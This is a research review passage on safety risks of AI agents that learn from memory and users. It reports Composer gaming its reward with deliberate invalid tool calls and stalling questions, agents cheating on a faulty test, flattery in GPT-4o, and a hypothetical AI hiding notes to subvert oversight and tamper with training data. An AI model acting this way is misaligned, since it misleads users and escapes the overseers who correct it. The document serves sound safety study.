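Some papers report how many interactions it takes for agents to drift. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, with detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions and a fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 percent in systems that had drifted.

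These numbers come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows in which several agents cooperated, modelled on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The rates depend on how the simulation makes agents change, so they cannot show that real agents change as quickly. The paper's very small p-values show only that the simulated groups differed from each other. Its discussion also refers to "our data" from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months, which a reader could mistake for records of real use.

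Rath's lasting contribution may be the Agent Stability Index, a proposed way to quantify drift. It combines 12 measures, such as which tools an agent chooses and how often people have to step in, into a score from 0 to 1. An agent counts as drifting if its score stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions. Researchers could apply the index to real agents, but they would first have to check that the weighting of the measures and the threshold make sense.

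Chu's survey reports that behaviour diverges markedly after about 1,000 interactions. Chu calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate and credits it to Lam and colleagues, but their paper doesn't contain the figure, or any experiment or simulation. They only hypothesise that drift grows roughly in proportion to task length, and suggest testing this on tasks of more than 100 turns. The estimate couldn't have come from the ten agent security benchmarks Chu examined either, because Chu found that none of them tested effects that build up across sessions.

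A different paper does report 1,000 steps, but they are simulated. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, sorted models' responses into five kinds of behaviour and calculated their entropy,

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where p_i is the share of responses of kind i. Models without much safety training drifted upwards at a reported rate of 0.013 per step, while models trained to follow instructions, the kind that companies release, stayed almost flat.

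The rise of 0.013 per step cannot have lasted long. With five kinds of behaviour, S cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.61, and at that rate it would go from zero to the limit in 124 steps. S also measures how varied the behaviour is rather than how bad, so it would be zero if every response were harmful in the same way.

Tests on real models don't support a single threshold. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested whether four Claude models changed how they presented themselves during long programming sessions. Sonnet 4.5 had passed the paper's threshold for drift by the first step, Haiku 4.5 by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, but Opus 4.1 had not passed it after 1,500 steps. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), programming agents broke their standing instructions more often when their environment repeatedly pressured them to prioritize a value such as security. This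 pressure had a consistent effect, while the number of steps had a much less consistent one. Both papers studied long stretches of continuous work, so they provide little evidence about memory carried between sessions.

Records of real failures do not show how fast drift occurs either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classed 56 of 695 known failures, or 8 percent, as behaviour that had drifted over repeated interactions, but nobody knows how many agents ran for equally long without drifting.

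### Which remedies worked

Shao and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, an instruction telling the model to treat its memories as references rather than rules and to decide independently. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, and the attack success rate fell from 20.6 to 13.1 percent. In the 40 invented histories, the rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. The instruction is easy to add, but it restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

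Summarising saves space, but in these experiments it often made results worse. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study, designs that retrieved summaries tended to cause more violations than those that retrieved the original text. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or summarise each record mostly kept records as they were, and solved twice as many puzzles as agents forced to summarise. Agents that could only keep or delete records did just as well. Keeping the original records may not work indefinitely, because they grow with every task and will eventually be too long to use.

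Limiting retrieval to recent entries kept violations low in the simulated offices, but an assistant with this limit could not retrieve a client's instructions from last spring. The eight designs also differed in other ways, so the limit may not fully explain the difference in violations.

A system can also wait before it stores anything. *LifeMem* held new experiences back until it had five of the same kind, then stored them together. This recovered 45 percent of the performance that GPT-4o-mini had lost when tasks came in random order, and 65 percent for a DeepSeek model. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, argue that an agent should sometimes refuse to store a lesson even when its experience seems to confirm it repeatedly, because making the same mistake five times does not provide five independent pieces of evidence.

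Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a monitor that reviews the retrieved entries before the model answers. If it flags a problem, the software can remove those entries, answer without memory or ask for a check. The monitor caught 97 percent of violations in the medical practice and 98 percent at the registrar. But judging from its other scores, about half of its alarms in the practice and around 60 percent at the registrar were false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only means answering without memory, but it would waste a lot of time if a person had to investigate each one.

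Lam and colleagues propose a more complete system that nobody has tested yet. It would reject new entries that contradict protected facts, give less weight to old entries, and regularly compare the working memory with a permanent record of what happened. If each rewrite of the memory adds an error of at most 0.002, the total could reach 1 after 500 rewrites. If the system corrected its memory every 50 rewrites, the error added between corrections would never exceed 0.1. This assumes that each correction removes nearly all the accumulated error, which is the hard part. Strict checks can also block real changes, such as a user's new address.

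### Memory compared with weight changes

People can read a text memory more easily than a change to the weights, but reading it may not be enough to spot a danger. The strategies that weakened the programming agent's refusals were advice about repairing software, and someone checking them for dangerous content could easily have approved them.

Memory is also easier to reverse. If the weights are frozen, an operator can clear the whole store and restore the behaviour the company tested. Removing one harmful lesson is harder once the system has summarised it. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant read in two emails that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It stored the range as a general fact, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting either email would have left the range in the summary. Other stored copies can also survive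 deletion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private.

Changed weights may be difficult to repair without restoring the old checkpoint. Shao and colleagues also studied models that train on problems they set themselves. This training made one model with seven billion weights less safe. A short round of safety training then raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its rate before it trained on its own problems.

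The size of the effects is hardest to compare. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, memory cut refusals by 45 percentage points, an effect as large as many of the fine-tuning results. Safety declined gradually in their self-training experiments, while the customer-service agent with memory changed abruptly. But Shao and colleagues used different models and mostly different tests for the two kinds of learning, which may explain the contrast.

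None of these studies gave the same model the same experience both as stored notes and as weight updates, then compared the safety of the two versions. To do that, researchers could take six months of work from one office, store it as notes for one group of copies, train it into adapters for another, and give the same requests to both groups and to a frozen copy with neither notes nor adapters.

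## What happens when copies share what they learn

In most of the experiments so far, each copy learned only from its own work. A company can also pool what its copies learn, by giving them a shared memory store or by training them on each other's records.

If each copy learns separately, a harmful lesson affects only that copy, but the company has a separate history to audit for each one. Pooling what they learn keeps the copies alike and leaves one store to check, but it spreads mistakes as readily as useful lessons. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that corrupt entries can spread faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain them, because every agent trusts the shared store.

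As an illustration, suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of storing a harmful lesson in any month. With separate stores, about one copy a month goes wrong. With a shared store, the chance that at least one copy adds a harmful lesson is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and all 1,000 copies can then read it. The harmful lesson is easier to look for, however. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one bad copy among 1,000 with separate stores, an auditor would have to examine 950 of them.

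### What pooling adds

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate memory for 20 simulated users with tasks on recorded web pages. All the example sessions for a website went to one user and the test tasks for that site went to another, so an assistant with only its own user's memory had never seen the site. Across four models, assistants without memory got 32 to 38 percent of steps right. With only their own user's memory, they got 41 to 45 percent right, and sharing memory between users added another 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points.

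Sharing helped less when an assistant already knew more. In tests with one of the models, it added 4.10 points when users had no experience of the site in question, 1.30 points when they had experience of about half the sites, and nothing when they had experience of nearly all of them. Sharing would therefore help a new employee's copy more than a copy that had done the same job for a year.

Poor lessons did more damage in shared memory. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, accuracy fell by 5.9 points with shared memory and 1.5 points with separate memory. The separate memories covered other websites, so their quality may have mattered less. But a deployed system would learn mostly from agents' attempts, so the main result is somewhat optimistic.

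Pooling can also save time. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their experience reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each. A single agent needed 500 questions, the same total, to do as well.

The best copies may perform worse after sharing memories with weaker ones. *EpiCon* (2026) reports average gains of 3.2 and 4.2 points when systems used memories built by a different model or different agent software. On one test, though, the score of OpenAI's Codex fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after a weaker system added to Codex's memory store. The weaker system's score rose from 52.3 to 65.9 after Codex added to that system's store.

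Some information should not go into a common pool. Hu and colleagues let assistants look up other users' preferences, which were labeled and came with an instruction not to apply them, but some assistants applied them anyway. Their own design shares procedures but looks up preferences only in the current user's store. A pooled store can also reveal private information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a search returned one user's entries to another. Either splitting the store or checking who owned each entry prevented this.

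### Values that favour their own spread

A shared memory might also favour some values over others. Alex Mallen, one of the researchers who answered the LessWrong questionnaire, made this argument in 2025 in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. "Memetic" refers to ideas that pass from one mind to another, by analogy with genes. The argument has four premises:

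1. Developers will give AI systems long-term memory that many copies can read and write, because it is useful.
2. Some copies will, at least occasionally, come to want lasting influence over the world.
3. Such a copy has a reason to make later copies share its aims, since they can carry on the work. A copy that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason.
4. Many aims of this kind are dangerous.

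If later copies accept what they read, a disposition that was rare at release could become common. Mallen imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does little about this, but it occasionally leaves a note that people cannot read, urging later copies to care more. Eventually copies care enough to secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

The third premise applies to good aims too, since a copy that cared about its users' long-term safety would have a reason to leave warnings. The argument also assumes that later copies would adopt an aim they read about, but they might reject or report it. Mallen called the risk speculative, and said that nobody had seen clear, concrete examples or knew what kind of memory the values would spread through. Some kinds of learning would make it harder for values to spread. For example, a copy cannot easily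 send a specific message to its successors if people's ratings decide which behaviour the developer reinforces.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Mallen's proposals all give up some of the benefits of shared learning or require extra work.

| Countermeasure | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the store in readable text | People and monitors can look for suspicious notes | Text may work less well than other kinds of memory, and a copy could hide a message in harmless-looking text |
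| Keep several separate stores, or run some copies without memory | A value cannot reach every copy | Copies miss useful lessons from elsewhere, and auditors have more stores to check |
| Periodically clear the store or restore an old checkpoint | This removes whatever has built up | It also removes useful lessons |
| Repeat safety audits during use | Auditors can catch changes that happen after release | Audits take substantial resources, and the auditing team may be busy with the next model |
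| Use a reviewer without the shared memory | The reviewer cannot pick up a value from the store | It may miss bad actions because it lacks context, and it needs extra computation |

Resets work in this scenario because the developer can return to the released version of the model, which was mostly well behaved. The developer could also ask the model whether its memory shows signs of a spreading value, though a copy that had adopted the value might not report it. Redwood Research's article suggests that asking the model for help, repeating audits and using a reviewer without memory could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability.

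*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses less confidence in reviewers. A reviewer that shares the memory could use it to coordinate with the copies it checks, but a reviewer without the memory would know less than the copies do. A weaker but more trusted model could do the reviewing, though copies that saw its scores might learn how to get past it. The essay suggests withholding an update until the reviewer has approved the output that the update comes from.

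### Tests with planted goals

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested the third premise and whether later copies would act on what they read. The researchers instructed an agent to hold an unwanted goal that it could not act on in its current session. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then worked with the first agent's memory.

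In 58 percent of runs, the first agent left the goal in memory and the second acted on it. The rate was 18 percent when the first agent's instructions described what it cared about but stated no goal, and zero when it had ordinary instructions. In ten cases the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. Some goals remained effective throughout, but in one case an agent in a later session recognised the note as hostile and added a warning.

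These rates do not measure how often the problem would arise in practice, because the researchers searched for instructions that produced it. The study also does not show that values aimed at lasting influence spread best. More harmful goals were passed on less often than milder ones, in 48 percent of runs compared with 68 percent.

The results also suggest that readable memory is only a partial safeguard. In a matched set of tests, using a model to screen each note before storage reduced the rate from 71 to 34 percent. Notes about milder goals were the hardest to catch because they looked like ordinary policies. Removing the memory tool still left a rate of 11 percent, because agents put notes in shared files instead.

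In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. Such an idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that an agent holding the idea passes it on at each meeting. If p is 0.25, each agent must meet more than four others. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the idea on.

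The ideas changed as they spread. In some chains, the original belief faded but the habit of passing something on survived. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas this way but no evidence of great success.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports that Adele Lopez described "spiral personas" that persuaded users to call them up in many chats, share prompts that recreate them and post descriptions of them online. This is weak evidence about shared memory, because people carried the personas from one chat to the next. The reports also have no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the personas influenced users and how much users were simply keen to keep them going. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed similar themes, such as resonance and consciousness, in their planted ideas, but attributed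 these themes largely to the habits of the model that wrote the ideas.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

The largest set of controlled experiments concerns agents that see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specially to pass the faulty test.

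When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. A further experiment traced the higher rate to a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

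Vaid tested the effect of other agents' cheating by planting cheats in the record and changing one feature at a time. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record carried no labels and one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning. This suggests checking a lesson in shared memory before other copies see it, since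 a later correction may not undo its effect.

The experiments provide much less evidence of lasting change. Vaid tested whether cheating would carry over to a second problem with an empty record.

| Who solved the second problem | After an accepted cheat on the first | After an empty record on the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70 percent cheated | 32 percent cheated |
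| A fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39 percent cheated | 32 percent cheated |

With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily explain the seven-point difference between the fresh agents. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

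Vaid's experiments show that cheating can spread quickly through a shared task. The agents had fixed weights, and the experiments did not follow a shared memory over weeks of use, so they do not show whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory or training set would cause lasting misbehaviour. Das and colleagues found that notes could carry bad behaviour into later sessions, but their first agents had a goal to pass on, while Vaid's had only seen a shortcut. This difference fits Mallen's third premise, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

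### Traits hidden in training data

Copies can also share what they learn when one is trained on another's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers from its answers, then fine-tune a "student" model on what remains. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may choose cats more often than before.

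This matters for deployed copies because the effect tends to be strongest when both models start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d. For a given input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs, its weights move by about ηJᵀJd. The movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

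d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. Training on numbers can therefore move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the liking for cats may come with them. If the models start with unrelated weights, this argument no longer applies.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured the difference in small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Among students whose preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, but 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order. Identical weights were not strictly necessary. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of the numbers it generated, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.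 *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between two families of larger models.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes animal preferences passing through eight kinds of training task besides number sequences, including summarising text. The strength of the effect varied widely. In the summarising task, a preference for whales passed almost every time, while one for giraffes never did.

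The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they retrained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues produced it that way in a very small model. It also depended on the standing instructions. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when it had the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9 percent without them. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent.

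These experiments show that when a company trains one copy on another's work, it cannot rely on removing suspicious words to stop preferences from passing between them. The preferences tested were mostly harmless, so the experiments do not show how readily a dangerous value would pass. Sharing readable notes avoids this route, because reading a note does not change a copy's weights.

A trait can also survive several rounds of such training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the teacher generated, and repeated the process for ten generations. On average across three such chains, the first student mentioned owls in 55.6 percent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 percent, while the original model never mentioned them. The researchers had chosen two of the three teachers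 because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so other chains might lose the trait sooner. When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed traces of the preference, which an auditor who read only their answers would have missed.

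## Case reports of deployed models trained on their users

In the experiments on shared learning, researchers chose what the copies would learn. When a company trains a released model on its users, what the model learns depends on people who may be joking, hostile or fond of praise. Most published accounts of such training come from a few companies describing their own models, though some include trials on large numbers of real users.

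### Two early chatbots

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on Wednesday, March 23, 2016. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began repeating users' offensive remarks within hours and then produced its own. By Friday, Microsoft had taken Tay offline and its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised. The company blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse it and promised to learn from the episode.

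Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests. Neowin reported that some of its most hateful tweets came from users telling it to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning.

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, to adults in the United States on August 5, 2022. Users could rate each message and give a reason for disliking it. Meta collected the ratings first and retrained the model later. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes methods that filtered out suspicious feedback or gave it less weight, partly by using each user's behaviour across conversations to judge how far to trust them.

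Meta's chatbot caused offence within days of its release. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to say that Jews were overrepresented among America's richest people. Meta had only begun to collect the data for retraining, so learning from users cannot explain the remark.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30 percent of participants had adversarial or toxic conversations with the chatbot, although the researchers called their dividing line relatively arbitrary. Users' ratings were also unreliable, since paid reviewers found nothing wrong with 46 percent of the messages that users had marked as inappropriate. Meta therefore trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, on the reviewers' judgements as well as the users' ratings, and used its scores to retrain the chatbot.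 The share of good responses rose from 85.3 to 94.4 percent. The researchers concluded that repeating the process would probably improve the chatbot further.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a failure in ChatGPT, a much larger product. GPT-4o was then one of its main models. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trained a base model on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI tested many small changes to this process separately, then combined them into one model.

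The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

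0.7 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w, or w > 0.25.

When one change raises w from zero to 0.15, training still favours the frank answer. Two such changes together raise w to 0.30, and training then favours flattery, even though testing either change alone would have revealed no problem.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Its safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

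OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly raised sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic, but managers approved it because people who had it came back more often. In both accounts, user data outweighed the testers' judgement, but the accounts differ on how specific the warning was.

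OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

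OpenAI said it had seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. It gave no figures and did not explain how memory had this effect. The statement is consistent with the experiments in which a profile of the user made models more agreeable, but it does not confirm them. Restoring the old weights would not have removed any notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users while the flattering version was running, and OpenAI did not say what happened to them.

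The company promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

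The rollback removed every change at once, so it could not show which one had caused the damage. It also may not have removed the whole problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, the month before the update, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

### Meta's trials of user ratings as a reward

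Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured the effect of such a reward more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by changing only its weight in training. They used people's heart reactions to messages from the Meta AI chatbot to train a reward model that predicted which answers would get a heart, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live trial, with at least a million prompts for each.

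| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28 percent increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The same version wrote "bye" in almost 21,000 more messages per million.

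Training on hearts also discouraged caution. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Barez had predicted the same pressure in the CodeBot thought experiment. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter it. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both retrained versions.

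Meta has also retrained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025. Each had to pass automated safety tests and withstand attacks by human testers. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight increased both the share of people who used the characters and how much those people used them.

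Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user conversations, Meta's reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, but on internal prompts the figure was only 43.7 percent. Training had fitted version 12 too closely to the reward model's training data. In the live trial, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning and checks more closely.

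The A/B test revealed version 12's fault because people used that version less. A fault that people enjoyed would have increased usage, as flattery seems to have done at OpenAI. The response checks that Nie and colleagues list include positive tone and needless refusals, but not flattery.

### How Cursor retrains Composer

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, updates its models much more often. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and zero if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

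0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The retrained Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

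1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards. Signs of success or failure include whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the weights, and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant declines.
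5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes to users and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data up to date. This matters because reinforcement learning works best on answers from the same version of the model that it is changing. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of the retrained Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller gains are. They also do not say whether the test suites cover refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning often weakened in the laboratory.

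At five hours a cycle, Cursor could release 67 versions in the two weeks allowed for a full audit in the earlier example. Small losses could also go undetected if the tests compare each version only with the one before it. If each version were half a percent worse at something than the last, each test might show no significant decline, but after a week of 34 versions the model would be about 16 percent worse. Comparing it with a fixed older checkpoint would reveal the decline.

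### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the score without doing the job better. Composer learned two ways to do this in live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so that the failure wouldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as bad examples.

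The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. This fault was harder to recognise than the first because good programmers also ask questions when a request is unclear. But Composer's questions kept increasing, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

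In both cases, Composer had learned to get zero instead of a likely negative score. Tab's reward also makes this possible, but Cursor intended it there, since an autocomplete tool should make no suggestion when its confidence is low. The second trick could have improved one of the published measures, because if a model avoids difficult edits, a larger share of its remaining edits will probably survive. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the A/B test took place before or after the fix.

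They argue that live training makes gaming more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users notice bad work and each trick becomes a bug report. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. Live training exposes gaming best where users quickly notice a fault and dislike it. A programmer who gets a broken command has a reason to complain, but someone whose business plan receives lavish praise may give it a thumbs-up.

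Users also adapt to the model, which complicates every trial of this kind. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a model can improve its score by leading people to send prompts it already handles well. If programmers learned to give Composer only small jobs, they would send fewer dissatisfied replies even if it had not improved at any job. Conversely, a new model may be better at tasks its users have stopped attempting, and a short trial would miss the improvement.

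### Later reports from Cursor and a comparable firm

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that Cursor was still releasing updates every few hours but called live training quite inefficient. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. With a real user, it gets only one attempt, and a strange result spoils that person's work. People won't use a model enough to provide feedback unless it is already good, so most of the training still happens in simulations. Cassano expected the update cycle to lengthen as Composer took on longer tasks, because users would take longer to judge the results.

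Live training has one advantage over simulation. Cassano said models can sometimes detect that they are in an artificial environment and try tricks there that they would not use with a real person.

Simulated training continued to produce such tricks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and in one it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor used automated monitoring to find the problem. The announcement describes new simulated tasks and training methods but does not mention live retraining, so it is unclear how much live use contributed to that version. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), putting the data and the training process under a much larger company.

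Cognition, which makes a competing programming tool, used people's reactions to adjust training between versions of its model, whereas Composer trained on live sessions. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which looks for bugs in new code. Staff tried each version at work, and the developers changed the reward or the tools before training the next. When an early version raised too many false alarms, they gave accuracy more weight than the number of bugs found. They also measured how long staff waited before switching to something else, and used this to penalise slow answers.

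### Speed, approval and repair

| Case | Time from use to a changed model | Who approved the change | What revealed the fault | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Reportedly hours | No review of what it picked up is reported | Offensive public tweets | Took it offline |
| BlenderBot 3 | Months | Meta's researchers, after filtering and tests | Users' screenshots and ratings | Retrained it on filtered data |
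| GPT-4o | A separate update, with tests before release | OpenAI, despite some testers' doubts | User feedback and internal signals after release | Changed its instructions, then restored the old version |
| Composer | About five hours | Cursor, if its test suites showed no significant decline | Monitoring, for the fall in edits | Corrected the reward and kept training |

A slow process with human approval did not protect OpenAI. Its testers had noticed something odd before the release, but the company gave more weight to a trial which found that people liked the model. Cursor's faster process left less room for human judgement, but its faults showed up in a figure that staff were already watching. In these cases, knowing what to measure seems to have mattered more than the time available for review.

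The cases differ most in how the companies could repair their models. OpenAI restored the old model for everyone in about a day because all its users had received the same update. Cursor could correct the reward and let later updates remove the habit. This method is quick, but users have a faulty model until the correction takes effect, and it works only if someone has identified the cause.

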